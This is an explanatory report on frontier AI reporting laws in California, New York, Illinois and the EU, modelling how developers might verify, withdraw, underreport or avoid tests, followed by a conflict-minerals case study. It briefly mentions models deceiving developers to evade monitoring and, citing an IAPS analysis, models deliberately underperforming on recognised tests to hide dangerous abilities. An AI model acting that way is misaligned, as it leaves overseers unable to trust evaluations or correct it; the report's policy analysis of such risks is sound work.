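# How AI developers respond to mandatory reporting on dangerous capabilities and third-party components

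## What developers must report, and the ways they can respond

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, are the firms that train the largest general-purpose AI models. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each passed a law requiring these firms to report on the dangers of their most capable models, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or could carry out a cyberattack without human supervision. Other rules, mostly European, cover third-party components, which are the models, datasets, software libraries and services that one firm makes and another builds into its product.

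Laws of this kind impose due diligence duties, which require a firm to look into the risks in its own products or suppliers, act on them and usually report the result. A firm that must report a risk can check each case or leave the risky area altogether. The best direct measurements of this choice come from conflict minerals, banking, privacy law and pathogen research, because the AI duties are too new. Two of the three American laws do not start until January 2027, and the evidence on AI developers consists mainly of surveys, scores of published documents and individual cases.

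### Duties to report on capabilities

The three American laws share most of their wording. California's SB 53 came first, in September 2025, after the governor had vetoed an earlier bill on frontier models. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the law's text, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ basic arithmetic operations. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer whose corporate group took in more than $500 million in the previous year counts as large and has heavier duties. Only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold so far, but analysts cited in Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

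These developers must report on "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. Risk from information that anyone could find elsewhere in similar form does not count.

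A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier framework. The framework describes how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). With each new or substantially modified model, the developer must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments under the framework, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The system card or model card that developers commonly publish with a release can serve as this report. Smaller frontier developers must publish a report too, but it needs only basic details, such as the release date, languages and intended uses. A large developer must also send the state a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic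 risk from models it uses in-house.

Critical safety incidents have their own reporting channel. Four kinds of event qualify:

- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's deception of its own developer to get round monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk

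Every incident type except the deception case requires actual harm. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the official analysis of the bill, records that amendments narrowed some incident types in this way and folded the term "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk". A worrying test result that has caused no harm is therefore not usually an incident, and the public learns of it only if it appears in the transparency report.

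| Law | Computing threshold | Deadline for incident reports | Recipient | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | 72 hours | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 |
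| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | European AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

In all three states, a developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, follows California's law closely, but its reporting period starts at a different point. California gives a developer 15 days from the day it discovers an incident, while New York gives it 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough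 to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief test. As worded, the laws give a developer that delays reaching a conclusion more extra time in California than in the other two states.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315. The enacted text, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the rules on frameworks and transparency reports. The auditor sees unredacted documents and may have no financial interest in the developer. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the findings. Neither California nor New York has an equivalent, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Large developers must register with the state from January 2027,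 and the framework and audit duties begin a year later. The start date for incident reports is less certain. The section on them has no date of its own, which suggests January 2027, but National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* gives 2028.

None of the three laws lists tests that a developer must run. The transparency report covers the assessments the developer made under its own framework, and the quarterly summary covers "any" assessment of in-house use. A large developer violates the law if it breaks its own framework, so it cannot simply drop a test it has promised, but it has wide discretion over what to promise. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53 and similar laws, describes the thinking behind this approach. In its account, the state trusts companies, which hold much of the relevant technical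 expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives public bodies the power to check the companies' claims.

European law goes further on testing. The AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose AI models that pose "systemic risk", which in practice means models above a tenth of the American computing threshold unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. The developer must evaluate such a model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI companies, set out how the accompanying Code of Practice fills in the detail. Signatories, who include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, assess four risks:

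- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- offensive cyber operations
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control

Signatories must give evaluators adequate access, and the recommended time is at least 20 business days before release. They must also bring in independent outside evaluators unless the new model counts as "similarly safe or safer". Firms that decline to sign, as Meta did, must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means and may face more requests for information.

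Incident reporting deadlines under the Code depend on the type of harm. A signatory has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. While the incident remains unresolved, the signatory must file a further report at least every four weeks. It must file a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

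The penalties differ by more than the table shows. For a firm with annual revenue of 500 million (in dollars or euros), the threshold for a "large" developer in America, the maximum fine for one violation in California is 0.2% of revenue, compared with 3% under the AI Act as adopted in 2024. State fines can add up over several violations, but the penalties for missing or false reports apply only to large developers, and only the attorney general can sue.

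In the United States, an October 2023 executive order also required firms to send the federal government safety-test results for models above the same 10²⁶ threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Much of what developers now report will stay confidential. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a confidential portal through which developers file incident reports and in-house risk summaries, and California, New York and Illinois all exempt these filings from public-records requests. California's emergency office will publish an anonymized yearly digest from 2027, so the public will not learn which models were involved (Johnson, 2025). New York's digest starts in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. Researchers must rely on the frameworks and transparency reports, from which developers may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive material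 if they describe and justify the removals.

### Duties about components

The American frontier laws regulate the firm that trained the model and contain very little on components. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies which only use, license, host or build on other firms' models are not frontier developers in New York. A frontier developer does not have to report the datasets, libraries or outside models that went into its own model. The laws mention combination with other software mainly to narrow the definition of catastrophic risk. Harm from a frontier model combined with other software does not count if the model did not materially contribute to it. The alert in the National Law Review nevertheless predicts that the Illinois law will change vendor contracts and the checks buyers make,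 because customers will have new safety documents to ask for.

Disclosure rules are already in force for one component, training data. California's AB 2013, in effect since January 2026, requires companies to disclose details of the data they used to train their models. According to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), it covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022. Unlike the frontier laws, it has no computing threshold. The EU AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content.

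Article 53 of the same Act also requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give firms that build on it enough documentation to understand what the model can and cannot do. This duty has applied to new models since August 2025. Openly licensed models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk. The provision does not require the firms to check the documentation they receive.

Two European rules place more responsibility on the buyer, but neither fully applies yet. The AI Act's chapter on high-risk systems (such as those used in hiring or credit scoring) requires the maker of a system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access each must provide. The Digital Omnibus, an EU amending package of July 2026, deferred that requirement. The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU regulation on the security of products that contain software, comes closest to a due diligence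 duty on components. A manufacturer must exercise due diligence when it integrates someone else's component, report any vulnerability it finds there to whoever maintains the component, and keep a software bill of materials, a structured list of what the product contains. Under the regulation as adopted in 2024, these duties apply from 11 December 2027. So far, manufacturers only have to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, a duty that began in September 2026.

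That regulation covers cybersecurity, not dangerous capabilities, so it could apply to a hidden back door in a supplied model but not to the model's skill at virology. Guidance on an SBOM for AI, which would add models and datasets to the list of contents, is voluntary. A developer that drops a supplier in 2026 may be preparing for a duty to check suppliers, but in most cases it is not yet bound by one.

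### Seven responses

Suppose a developer is training a model on ten third-party biology datasets, and the model may turn out to be good at virology. The developer's options under a reporting duty fall into seven groups, and it can combine several of them.

Under case-by-case verification, the developer examines each dataset. If three out of ten contain dangerous laboratory protocols, it drops those and keeps the other seven. It then tests the finished model and publishes what it found. If developers respond this way, the data should show them keeping some suppliers and capabilities in the risky class and dropping others, depending on each one's own features. Spending on tests should rise, and the published results should include some unfavorable findings.

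The developer withdraws if it drops all ten datasets without examining them, or removes all virology knowledge from the model. Banks call this de-risking. A researcher would expect withdrawal to shrink the whole class of datasets or capabilities, including the harmless ones, at about the time the duty starts, and to shrink it more among firms under the duty than among comparable firms outside it.

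In minimal disclosure, the developer still runs every test but publishes only one sentence saying that the model stayed below its risk threshold. The state laws require only "summaries", so a short report is not in itself unlawful. Signs of minimal disclosure include reports that follow the statutory headings and go no further, and reports that omit tests an outside evaluator has described elsewhere.

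A developer can read the scope of the duty narrowly and decide that it does not apply. It might treat its new model as a routine update rather than a "substantially modified version", and so owe no new transparency report. The laws make this easier because the developer's own framework describes how it decides when a modification is substantial. The definitions also leave room for a narrow reading by a firm that fine-tunes (trains further) a very large model from another company. The computing total for a frontier model includes the original training run, but a frontier developer is defined as a person who has itself used that much computing power. Signs of narrow reading would include frequent releases labeled as minor updates and public legal arguments about definitions.

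A developer's decision to avoid testing is harder to observe. A developer might cancel a planned trial in which novices attempt laboratory tasks with the model's help, because a bad result would have to go into the transparency report. Outsiders would see that tests run by similar firms are missing, or that testing stopped in the one area where results had begun to look alarming. Later, an independent evaluator may find a capability that the developer never reported. But firms also skip tests because of cost or a release date, and those reasons would explain the missing tests equally well. Evidence of motive has to come from internal documents or staff, and California and Illinois both protect risk-management employees who report violations or serious dangers to the authorities.

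A developer can route around the rule by continuing the activity but arranging it so that the duty falls on nobody, or on someone with lighter duties. For example, it could pay an independent start-up to train the model and then license the result. A firm that only licenses a model is not a frontier developer. The start-up is one, but its transparency report need not contain any risk assessment if its revenue is below $500 million and no larger company controls it. Moving the office out of state achieves little, because New York's law applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state. If developers were routing around the rule, data would show models or firms clustering just under a threshold, or work moving to places and companies outside the law while the total amount stayed level.

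Finally, the developer can contest the rule, for instance by asking a court to strike it down or by lobbying for a weaker version. This response leaves the most public record of the seven, in court filings, lobbying disclosures and the differences between drafts. New York's legislature originally passed an audit requirement like the one in Illinois, and NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that it was dropped after months of negotiation under heavy industry influence. OpenAI, however, endorsed the Illinois bill, including its audit requirement. Governments contest these laws too. Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) describes a federal task force that President Trump created in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws that are not "minimally burdensome". A developer that expects the task force to succeed has some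 reason to delay spending on compliance, and outsiders could mistake that delay for minimal disclosure.

### Why withdrawal can look like successful verification

Verification and withdrawal can produce the same public record. In the example, three of the ten datasets were dangerous. The developer uses seven datasets after verification and none after withdrawal, so the count of dangerous datasets in use is zero either way. Only the number of harmless datasets in use distinguishes the two responses. If a risky class has *N* members and a share *s* of them is harmless, perfect verification leaves *sN* members in use and withdrawal leaves none. This gap is easy to see when most of the class is harmless. If nine of the ten datasets had been dangerous, verification would have left only one, and an observer with noisy data could hardly tell that from withdrawal.

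The same problem affects reports on capabilities. We would expect a low score on a virology test if the developer had examined the model and found it harmless, but also if the developer had removed everything to do with virology beforehand. Both developers can truthfully publish that the risk is low. The order of events matters too. A firm may check two or three suppliers, conclude that checking the rest would cost more than they are worth, and leave, so its files contain real verification followed by withdrawal.

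To separate the two, a researcher has to look at the harmless cases closest to the dangerous ones. This is fairly practical for a released model, because the researcher can ask it ordinary questions about vaccines or plant viruses and see whether it has lost the ability to answer them along with the dangerous knowledge. It is harder for components, because the researcher needs to know which suppliers a developer had before the reporting duty began and which of them were safe, and none of the three state frontier laws requires developers to publish a list of their suppliers.

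## What economic theory predicts: check, withdraw or avoid knowing

A firm can check a component, use it unchecked or do without it, and will tend to choose whichever earns the most. A model with six quantities is enough to show why a firm might drop a class of components even when almost all of them are sound. Other models show why a firm might prefer not to test at all, and how heavy penalties can lead it to report so much that the reports lose their value.

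### A model of one component

Suppose a firm earns *m* if it uses a component. With probability *p* the component is bad: for example, a dataset contains dangerous laboratory protocols or a model has a hidden back door. If the firm uses a bad component, it loses *L* in fines, lawsuits and lost customers, but only with probability *q*, since the authorities and the public may never find out. The firm can pay *v* for a reliable check. If the check shows the component is bad, the firm drops it and earns nothing. The firm can also skip the component and use a safe substitute, which earns *a*.

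In the base case, *m* = 100, *p* = 0.05, *L* = 3,000, *v* = 30, *a* = 70 and *q* = 1, so every bad component in use leads to the loss.

| Choice | Payoff | Base case | Shared audit (*v* = 15) | Weak enforcement (*q* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use unchecked | *m* − *pqL* | −50 | −50 | **85** |
| Check first | (1 − *p*)*m* − *v* | 65 | **80** | 65 |
| Withdraw | *a* | **70** | 70 | 70 |

In the base case the firm withdraws and uses the substitute, although 95% of such components are sound. Using the component unchecked earns 100, but a 5% chance of losing 3,000 brings an expected loss of 150, so the firm loses 50 on average. Checking earns 95 on average, because the firm keeps the component 95% of the time. The check costs 30, which leaves 65, slightly less than the substitute earns. If several firms share one audit and the cost of checking, *v*, falls to 15, checking becomes the best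 choice. If weak enforcement instead lowers *q* to 0.1, the expected loss falls from 150 to 15 and the firm uses the component without checking it.

The firm prefers checking to withdrawal when *v* is less than (1 − *p*)*m* − *a*, which is 25 here. Neither *q* nor *L* appears in that condition, so heavier fines and more inspections can stop a firm from using components unchecked but don't affect whether it then checks or withdraws. With *v* at 30, the firm goes straight from unchecked use to withdrawal once *q* rises above 0.2. Doubling *L* lowers that threshold to 0.1, but the firm still withdraws. With *v* at 15, the firm switches to checking when *q* reaches about 0.13.

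Withdrawal is also poor evidence that a class was risky. With *v* at 30, the substitute earns the firm more than checking does for any *p* above zero, because even a component that is almost certainly sound earns just under 70 (100 − 30) once checked. Checking would earn more if the component were worth slightly more to the firm (*m* above about 105) or the substitute slightly less (*a* below 65).

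A regulator has most control over *L*, through fines, and over *q*, through inspections and protection for whistleblowers. It can lower *v* by publishing a standard test, running tests itself or accepting one audit for many buyers. It can lower *p* by naming bad suppliers, so that firms avoid them before any check. The market largely sets *m* and *a*, though a regulator can raise *a* by certifying a safe alternative, which makes withdrawal more attractive. Suppliers can also persuade the firm to check, which in the base case would take a discount of a little over 5. But the firm does not count the business that sound suppliers lose, so withdrawal can be wasteful overall even when it is best for the firm. Banks that closed whole classes of accounts and manufacturers that stopped buying minerals from Central Africa faced this kind of choice.

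A shared audit helps only if buyers can rely on it. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of research on disclosure, describe how certifiers can become lenient when their business depends on the firms they rate. Car emissions inspectors, for example, may pass failing cars because a reputation for easy passes attracts customers. Many local motor vehicle departments respond by testing the inspectors anonymously. Competition between certifiers can make this worse, because sellers shop for favorable ratings. Even under the Illinois audit rule, the developer hires its own auditor.

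### How the model changes for AI

AI firms have little history from which to estimate *p*. Suppose a firm thinks *p* is equally likely to be 1% or 20%. If it cares only about average earnings, it treats *p* as 10.5% and, with a shared audit, still checks, earning 74.5 on average. A more cautious firm might judge each option by its worst case. If *p* is 20%, checking earns 65, less than withdrawing would, so this firm withdraws. Earnings from unchecked use depend far more on *p*. With full enforcement, unchecked use earns 70 if *p* is 1% and loses 500 if *p* is 20%.

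The economic model also assumes a reliable check, and AI tests fall well short of that. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS, an AI model that recognizes a test may deliberately underperform to hide a dangerous ability. Suppose a check catches a bad component with probability *d*. The payoff from checking becomes (1 − *pd*)*m* − *p*(1 − *d*)*qL* − *v*. If the check misses one bad component in five, checking earns only 51 even with the cheap shared audit, and the firm withdraws. Checking beats the substitute only if it catches at least about 93% of bad components.

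A legislator could respond with a safe harbor, a rule that spares a firm the loss if it has done the check. Checking with the same imperfect test would then earn the firm 81, and the firm would keep the component. But a test that never catches anything would earn it 85, because it would never have to drop a component. A safe harbor therefore needs a minimum standard for the test.

Withdrawal is less likely when substitutes are scarce. A start-up that builds on a leading model may have nothing comparable to switch to. If *a* is 20 instead of 70, even the check that misses one bad component in five is worth paying for. Biology datasets are easier to replace, so the economic model predicts more withdrawal from datasets than from base models. For a developer's own capabilities, *a* is the value of the model without the risky ability. Removing detailed virology knowledge would probably cost a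 general chatbot little revenue, but removing the programming skill that makes a model useful for cyberattacks would cost a great deal. We therefore expect developers to test and restrict that skill rather than remove it.

### Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

In the component model, the firm bears the loss whether or not it knew about the problem. A reporting duty differs because a firm can report only what it knows.

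Economists usually start from a result they call unraveling. Dranove and Jin explain it for a market in which every seller knows the quality of its product and can prove it at no cost. The best seller discloses to stand out. The next best then discloses so that buyers do not group it with the worse sellers, and the process continues until only the worst seller is silent. Because buyers treat silence as a bad sign, no disclosure law is needed. The result no longer holds if sellers first have to find out how good their products are.

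In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) let sellers decide whether to test their products. They found that sellers will test and disclose the results if disclosure is voluntary but may fail to do so if it is mandatory, which they called paradoxical. Testing is free in this model, so without a disclosure law buyers assume that a silent seller has tested and is hiding a bad result. If a law requires disclosure and sellers obey it, a silent seller cannot have tested, so buyers have no reason to think its product is worse than average.

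Polinsky and Shavell's *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2010) studies the more realistic case in which testing costs money. Each firm can pay to learn how risky its product is, but buyers cannot see whether it has done so. In an example with invented numbers that follow the paper's equations for a straight-line demand curve, half of all products are safe and half are dangerous. A firm earns 100 if buyers know its product is safe, 16 if they know it is dangerous, and 49 if they know the firm has not tested it.

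If disclosure is mandatory, a firm that tests has an even chance of earning 100 or 16. The average is 58, which is 9 more than it would earn without testing. Suppose instead that disclosure is voluntary and half the firms test. A silent firm earns 36, because buyers suspect it may be hiding a bad result. A firm that tests has an even chance of earning 100 or 36, since it can withhold a bad result. The average is 68, so testing is worth 32. A firm whose test costs 20 will therefore test if disclosure is voluntary but not if it is mandatory. Mandatory disclosure reduces the value of testing because the firm can no longer hide a bad result and because buyers no longer penalize it for reporting no result.

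In this example, the duty discourages only tests that cost between 9 and 32. Firms run cheaper tests under either rule. For an AI developer, a trial in which novices attempt laboratory work for weeks costs much more than a set of multiple-choice virology questions, so a reporting duty is more likely to discourage the trial, which is also more informative.

Less testing is not always worse for society. Polinsky and Shavell show that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better, because firms learn more under voluntary disclosure but share only the good news. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that voluntary disclosure gives excessive incentives to acquire information, and that a disclosure duty is desirable for sellers. In that model, buyers, not sellers, may need the freedom to keep silent. The article is therefore a weak basis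 for objecting to disclosure duties on AI developers, who are sellers.

Shavell's result assumes that buyer and seller know equally little before any test. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, consider a homeowner who already suspects there is water under the house and could hire a surveyor to find out. If owners must disclose the survey, those with the strongest suspicions are the least likely to hire a surveyor, because they want buyers to mistake their houses for better ones.

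AI developers are in a similar position to this owner. They know what data went into a model and how its predecessors scored, so they can often make a good guess at the result of a full test before paying for it. In the basic version of Bar-Gill and Porat's model, a disclosure duty is still better than none, because without it buyers never hear the bad news and cannot act on it. Voluntary disclosure can work better than a duty if the seller is able to fix the problem before the sale, as a developer can by adding safeguards before release.

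Several other assumptions fit AI less well. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, bad news hurts a firm because customers buy less. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would not be the developer's customers, so customers have less reason to react, and a high score on a hacking test may even attract some customers. Fear of delays, lawsuits and regulators is a more plausible reason for an AI developer to avoid a test. Polinsky and Shavell also note that if firms have some prior idea of their own risks, buyers will infer from a missing test that the product is worse than average. That would weaken the incentive to skip tests, provided outsiders notice that a test is missing.

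In Polinsky and Shavell's model, if a firm is liable for all the harm its product causes, regardless of fault, customers no longer need to worry about the risk, so mandatory and voluntary disclosure give the same result. The firm still gains from testing because it learns its future costs. This reasoning is less convincing for a catastrophe whose damages would exceed the developer's assets.

The theory also assumes that the state can, at least sometimes, discover what a firm knows. If it cannot, a firm can test and conceal the result, and the duty has little effect on testing. But Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, found that a seller discloses less often as damages or the chance of being caught rise. This is probably because the damages in the model go to buyers, who will pay more for an asset if they expect compensation for anything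 the seller hid. Fines under the state AI laws do not compensate customers, so the result may not apply to them.

### Adding a duty to test

Polinsky and Shavell point out that a disclosure duty would not harm testing if the government could regulate testing perfectly. But actual rules cover only part of the risk. American bicycle manufacturers must test brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one. Mattress manufacturers must expose their products to a flame for 30 minutes, but need not test whether the smoke is toxic. An AI law that prescribed a fixed set of virology questions would have similar gaps.

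*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applies the argument to AI. If a company has to report only when it does a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum requirements for it, the company has an incentive to skip the assessment or do it less rigorously. The quarterly summaries of in-house risk under the state laws come close to this description, except where the developer's own framework commits it to a test.

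Arnold and Llerena recommend minimum requirements, along with regular reports that companies may aggregate and anonymize. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) had already warned that a legal duty to disclose safety tests might deter rigorous testing. They proposed safe harbors from liability, penalties for misreporting, and reports that hide the developer's name from competitors but not from the government. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind, which would benefit from a safe harbor.

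In the component model, a duty to test may not be enough to make a firm check a component. Under weak enforcement, the firm earns 85 by using the component unchecked. If the law effectively rules that out, the firm can earn 65 by checking or 70 by withdrawing, so it withdraws. A cheaper, shared audit is not enough on its own either, because it raises the payoff from checking only to 80, which is still less than 85. The firm checks only if it has both the duty to test and the shared audit.

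Reporting a bad result may bring further costs, such as a delayed release. If these costs total *R*, a developer that checks with the cheaper audit earns 80 − 0.05*R*, and withdrawing is again more profitable once *R* exceeds 200. Anonymous reporting and safe harbors could help by lowering *R*.

The EU requires developers to evaluate their most capable models, so theory predicts that developers will deliberately avoid testing less often there than under the American laws, and will withdraw more often where tests are expensive. This will be hard to confirm by comparing the EU with the United States, because most large developers serve both markets and a test run to comply with EU law may produce results that the developer then has to report in California.

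### Over-reporting

Penalties for missed reports can also produce too many reports. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, modeled banks that must report suspected money laundering. The model has five main ingredients:

- A report is short and cannot convey everything the bank knows.
- The government fines the bank for failing to report laundering, but never for reporting an innocent customer.
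- The bank is never certain whether a transaction is laundering.
- The bank must pay to monitor transactions before it can report the suspicious ones.
- Nobody can later reconstruct how suspicious a transaction looked at the time.

Suppose 10% of transactions are laundering, and the bank's monitoring classifies 90% of transactions correctly. A transaction that looks suspicious then has a 50% chance of being laundering, compared with about 1.2% for one that looks innocent. Half of the bank's reports are useful if it reports only the suspicious transactions, but only 10% are if it reports everything, which is no better than the government picking transactions at random.

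Suppose also that monitoring a transaction costs the bank $100, filing a report costs another $100, and the government uncovers 2% of unreported laundering. A fine between about $66,000 and $410,000 makes the bank monitor its transactions and report only the suspicious ones. Below that range, the bank saves money by not monitoring. Above it, even a 1.2% chance of laundering carries an expected fine of more than $100, so the bank reports everything. So as fines rise, successful prosecutions first increase and then fall back. Takáts calls this the "Information Laffer curve", after the curve that relates tax rates to tax revenue.

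American data looked consistent with the model. FinCEN, the federal agency that collects the reports, increased its fines for failing to report from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Banks' filings rose steeply over the same period, while prosecutions for money laundering had been declining since 1999. But these are national trends without a comparison group, and other changes could explain them.

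Evidence on individual banks is less discouraging. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) uses Italian data to compare banks' reports before and after inspections. Inspections led to more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. This shows that pressure can improve reporting, which is consistent with Takáts, whose model predicts useless reports only when the pressure is excessive.

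Most of the same conditions exist in AI reporting. Arnold and Llerena note that the state laws require little more than the date of an incident and a brief summary. Deciding whether a model has deceived its developer also takes judgment, and the laws set no penalty for an unnecessary but honest report. The scale is much smaller, however, because few developers must report, few events qualify and the fines are small relative to the size of the firms. For now, a state agency should be able to read every incident report it receives.

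Over-reporting is a more realistic concern for long transparency reports, where one alarming result may appear among hundreds of reassuring ones, and for component lists that name every known flaw in every library. Takáts suspected a similar effect in the annual reports that large American companies file with regulators, which grew from an average of 16 pages in 1950 to 126 in 2000.

Takáts proposes lower fines, a period of immunity for banks that report well, or a fee for each report. The fee matters because cheap reporting makes the problem worse. If software cut the cost of filing in the example from $100 to $10, the bank would monitor only if the fine were at least about $57,000, but any fine above $41,000 would make it report everything. No fine would then produce selective reports unless the government also charged a fee. AI developers can draft reports very cheaply with their own models,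 so a regulator that wants selective reports may have to limit their number or length.

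## Conflict minerals: trade figures and company filings

Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a US financial reform law of July 2010, requires listed companies to find out whether metals in their products fund armed conflict in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). Researchers can study how companies responded using more than a decade of trade figures, company filings and conflict records.

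### What section 1502 requires

The law covers four minerals: tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold. It applies to supplies from the DRC and nine neighboring countries. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, adopted the detailed rule in August 2012, and companies first filed in 2014. GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024), the final report in a series that Congress ordered from its audit office, describes three steps:

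1. A company that files reports with the SEC determines whether it makes products, or pays others to make them, in which one of the four minerals is necessary.
2. If so, it makes a "reasonable country-of-origin inquiry", usually by surveying its suppliers, and files a short public form.
3. If it has reason to believe that the minerals may have come from the ten countries and may not be scrap, it must trace their source and chain of custody, following a recognized due diligence framework. If that doesn't settle the doubt, it also files a longer conflict minerals report.

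Section 1502 does not ban the minerals. A company could buy from a mine that an armed group controls, say so in its report, and face no penalty. It risks penalties only if it makes no honest inquiry or files false information. Congress left it to customers, investors and campaigners to react to what companies disclose.

A company that can show its tin came from outside the region stops after the second step. This reduces its paperwork, so the duty gives companies a reason to leave the region even though it doesn't require them to.

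Courts and officials have since weakened the rule. In April 2014 an appeals court held that forcing companies to state that products had not been found "DRC conflict free" violated their freedom of speech. SEC staff then said that a company needed an independent audit only if it chose to call its products conflict free. In April 2017 they added that they would not recommend enforcement action against companies that skipped the third step. GAO notes that this guidance does not bind the commission. The first two steps remain compulsory, as Mondaq's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1 2026* notes.

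Congress may go further and repeal the requirements. A bill to do so, the U.S. House of Representatives' *To amend the Securities Exchange Act of 1934* (2026), went onto the House calendar in March 2026, the last step listed in LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026). In June, the chairman and vice chairman of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) asked President Trump in a letter to end the requirements, or at least revise or waive them.

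### The fall in exports

*No Blood in my Mobile* (Moreau-Kastler, 2025), an EU Tax Observatory working paper, measures how the region's exports of tin, tantalum and tungsten changed after July 2010. It leaves out gold, partly because Switzerland, which dominated the gold trade, did not report all of it until 2012.

A simple before-and-after comparison would mislead because metal prices and the conflict were also changing. The study therefore uses a triple-difference design, which also compares the three metals with other minerals from the same countries, such as copper and cobalt, and with the same metals from other countries. In an invented example, the region's exports of the three metals fall from 100 to 60 while its exports of other minerals rise from 100 to 150, so the three metals fall by 60% relative to the others. If exports of the three metals did not change relative to other minerals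 in the rest of the world, the estimated effect of the law is the full 60% fall.

Moreau-Kastler combines this with a "gravity" model of trade, in which exports from one country to another grow with the first country's output and the second country's spending, and shrink with the cost of trading between them. The model also accounts for each country's access to all other markets, so a new barrier on one route can push goods onto another. The data cover 152 exporting countries and 211 destinations.

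The region's exports of the three metals to most destinations were an estimated 76% lower than they would otherwise have been, about the effect of a 25% tariff. The standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 37% to 91%. The estimate excludes exports to opaque jurisdictions that Moreau-Kastler calls legal havens. Across all destinations, the estimated fall is about 58% and is not statistically significant. The 76% is also relative to trade that was growing elsewhere. In tonnage, the region's exports dropped to between 60% and 75% of their 2009 level in 2011 and 2012, and were back at their earlier level by 2017.

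Other producers gained. Their exports of the three metals rose by 24% according to the paper's introduction, or 22% according to its detailed results.

#### Diversion through opaque jurisdictions

The share of the region's three metals that went to legal havens rose by 15.7 percentage points. Legal havens are the most opaque quarter of 191 jurisdictions, scored on factors such as financial secrecy, hidden company ownership and poor cooperation with foreign authorities. Most of the diverted trade went to havens with metal-processing industries, mainly Switzerland, Luxembourg and Malaysia. Exports to trading hubs such as Hong Kong and Dubai fell, much as exports to the United States did.

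Once a smelter has melted ores from several countries together, nobody can tell where the metal came from. To see where the metal went next, Moreau-Kastler collected supplier lists filed by 739 American companies, which name 2,349 suppliers of the three metals. After 2010, the havens' exports shifted toward countries with many of these suppliers. The havens' exports to the United States doubled relative to their exports elsewhere. For some havens and metals, purchases from outside the region were too small to account for the amounts shipped to the main supplier countries, though local mines or old stocks might explain some of the gap.

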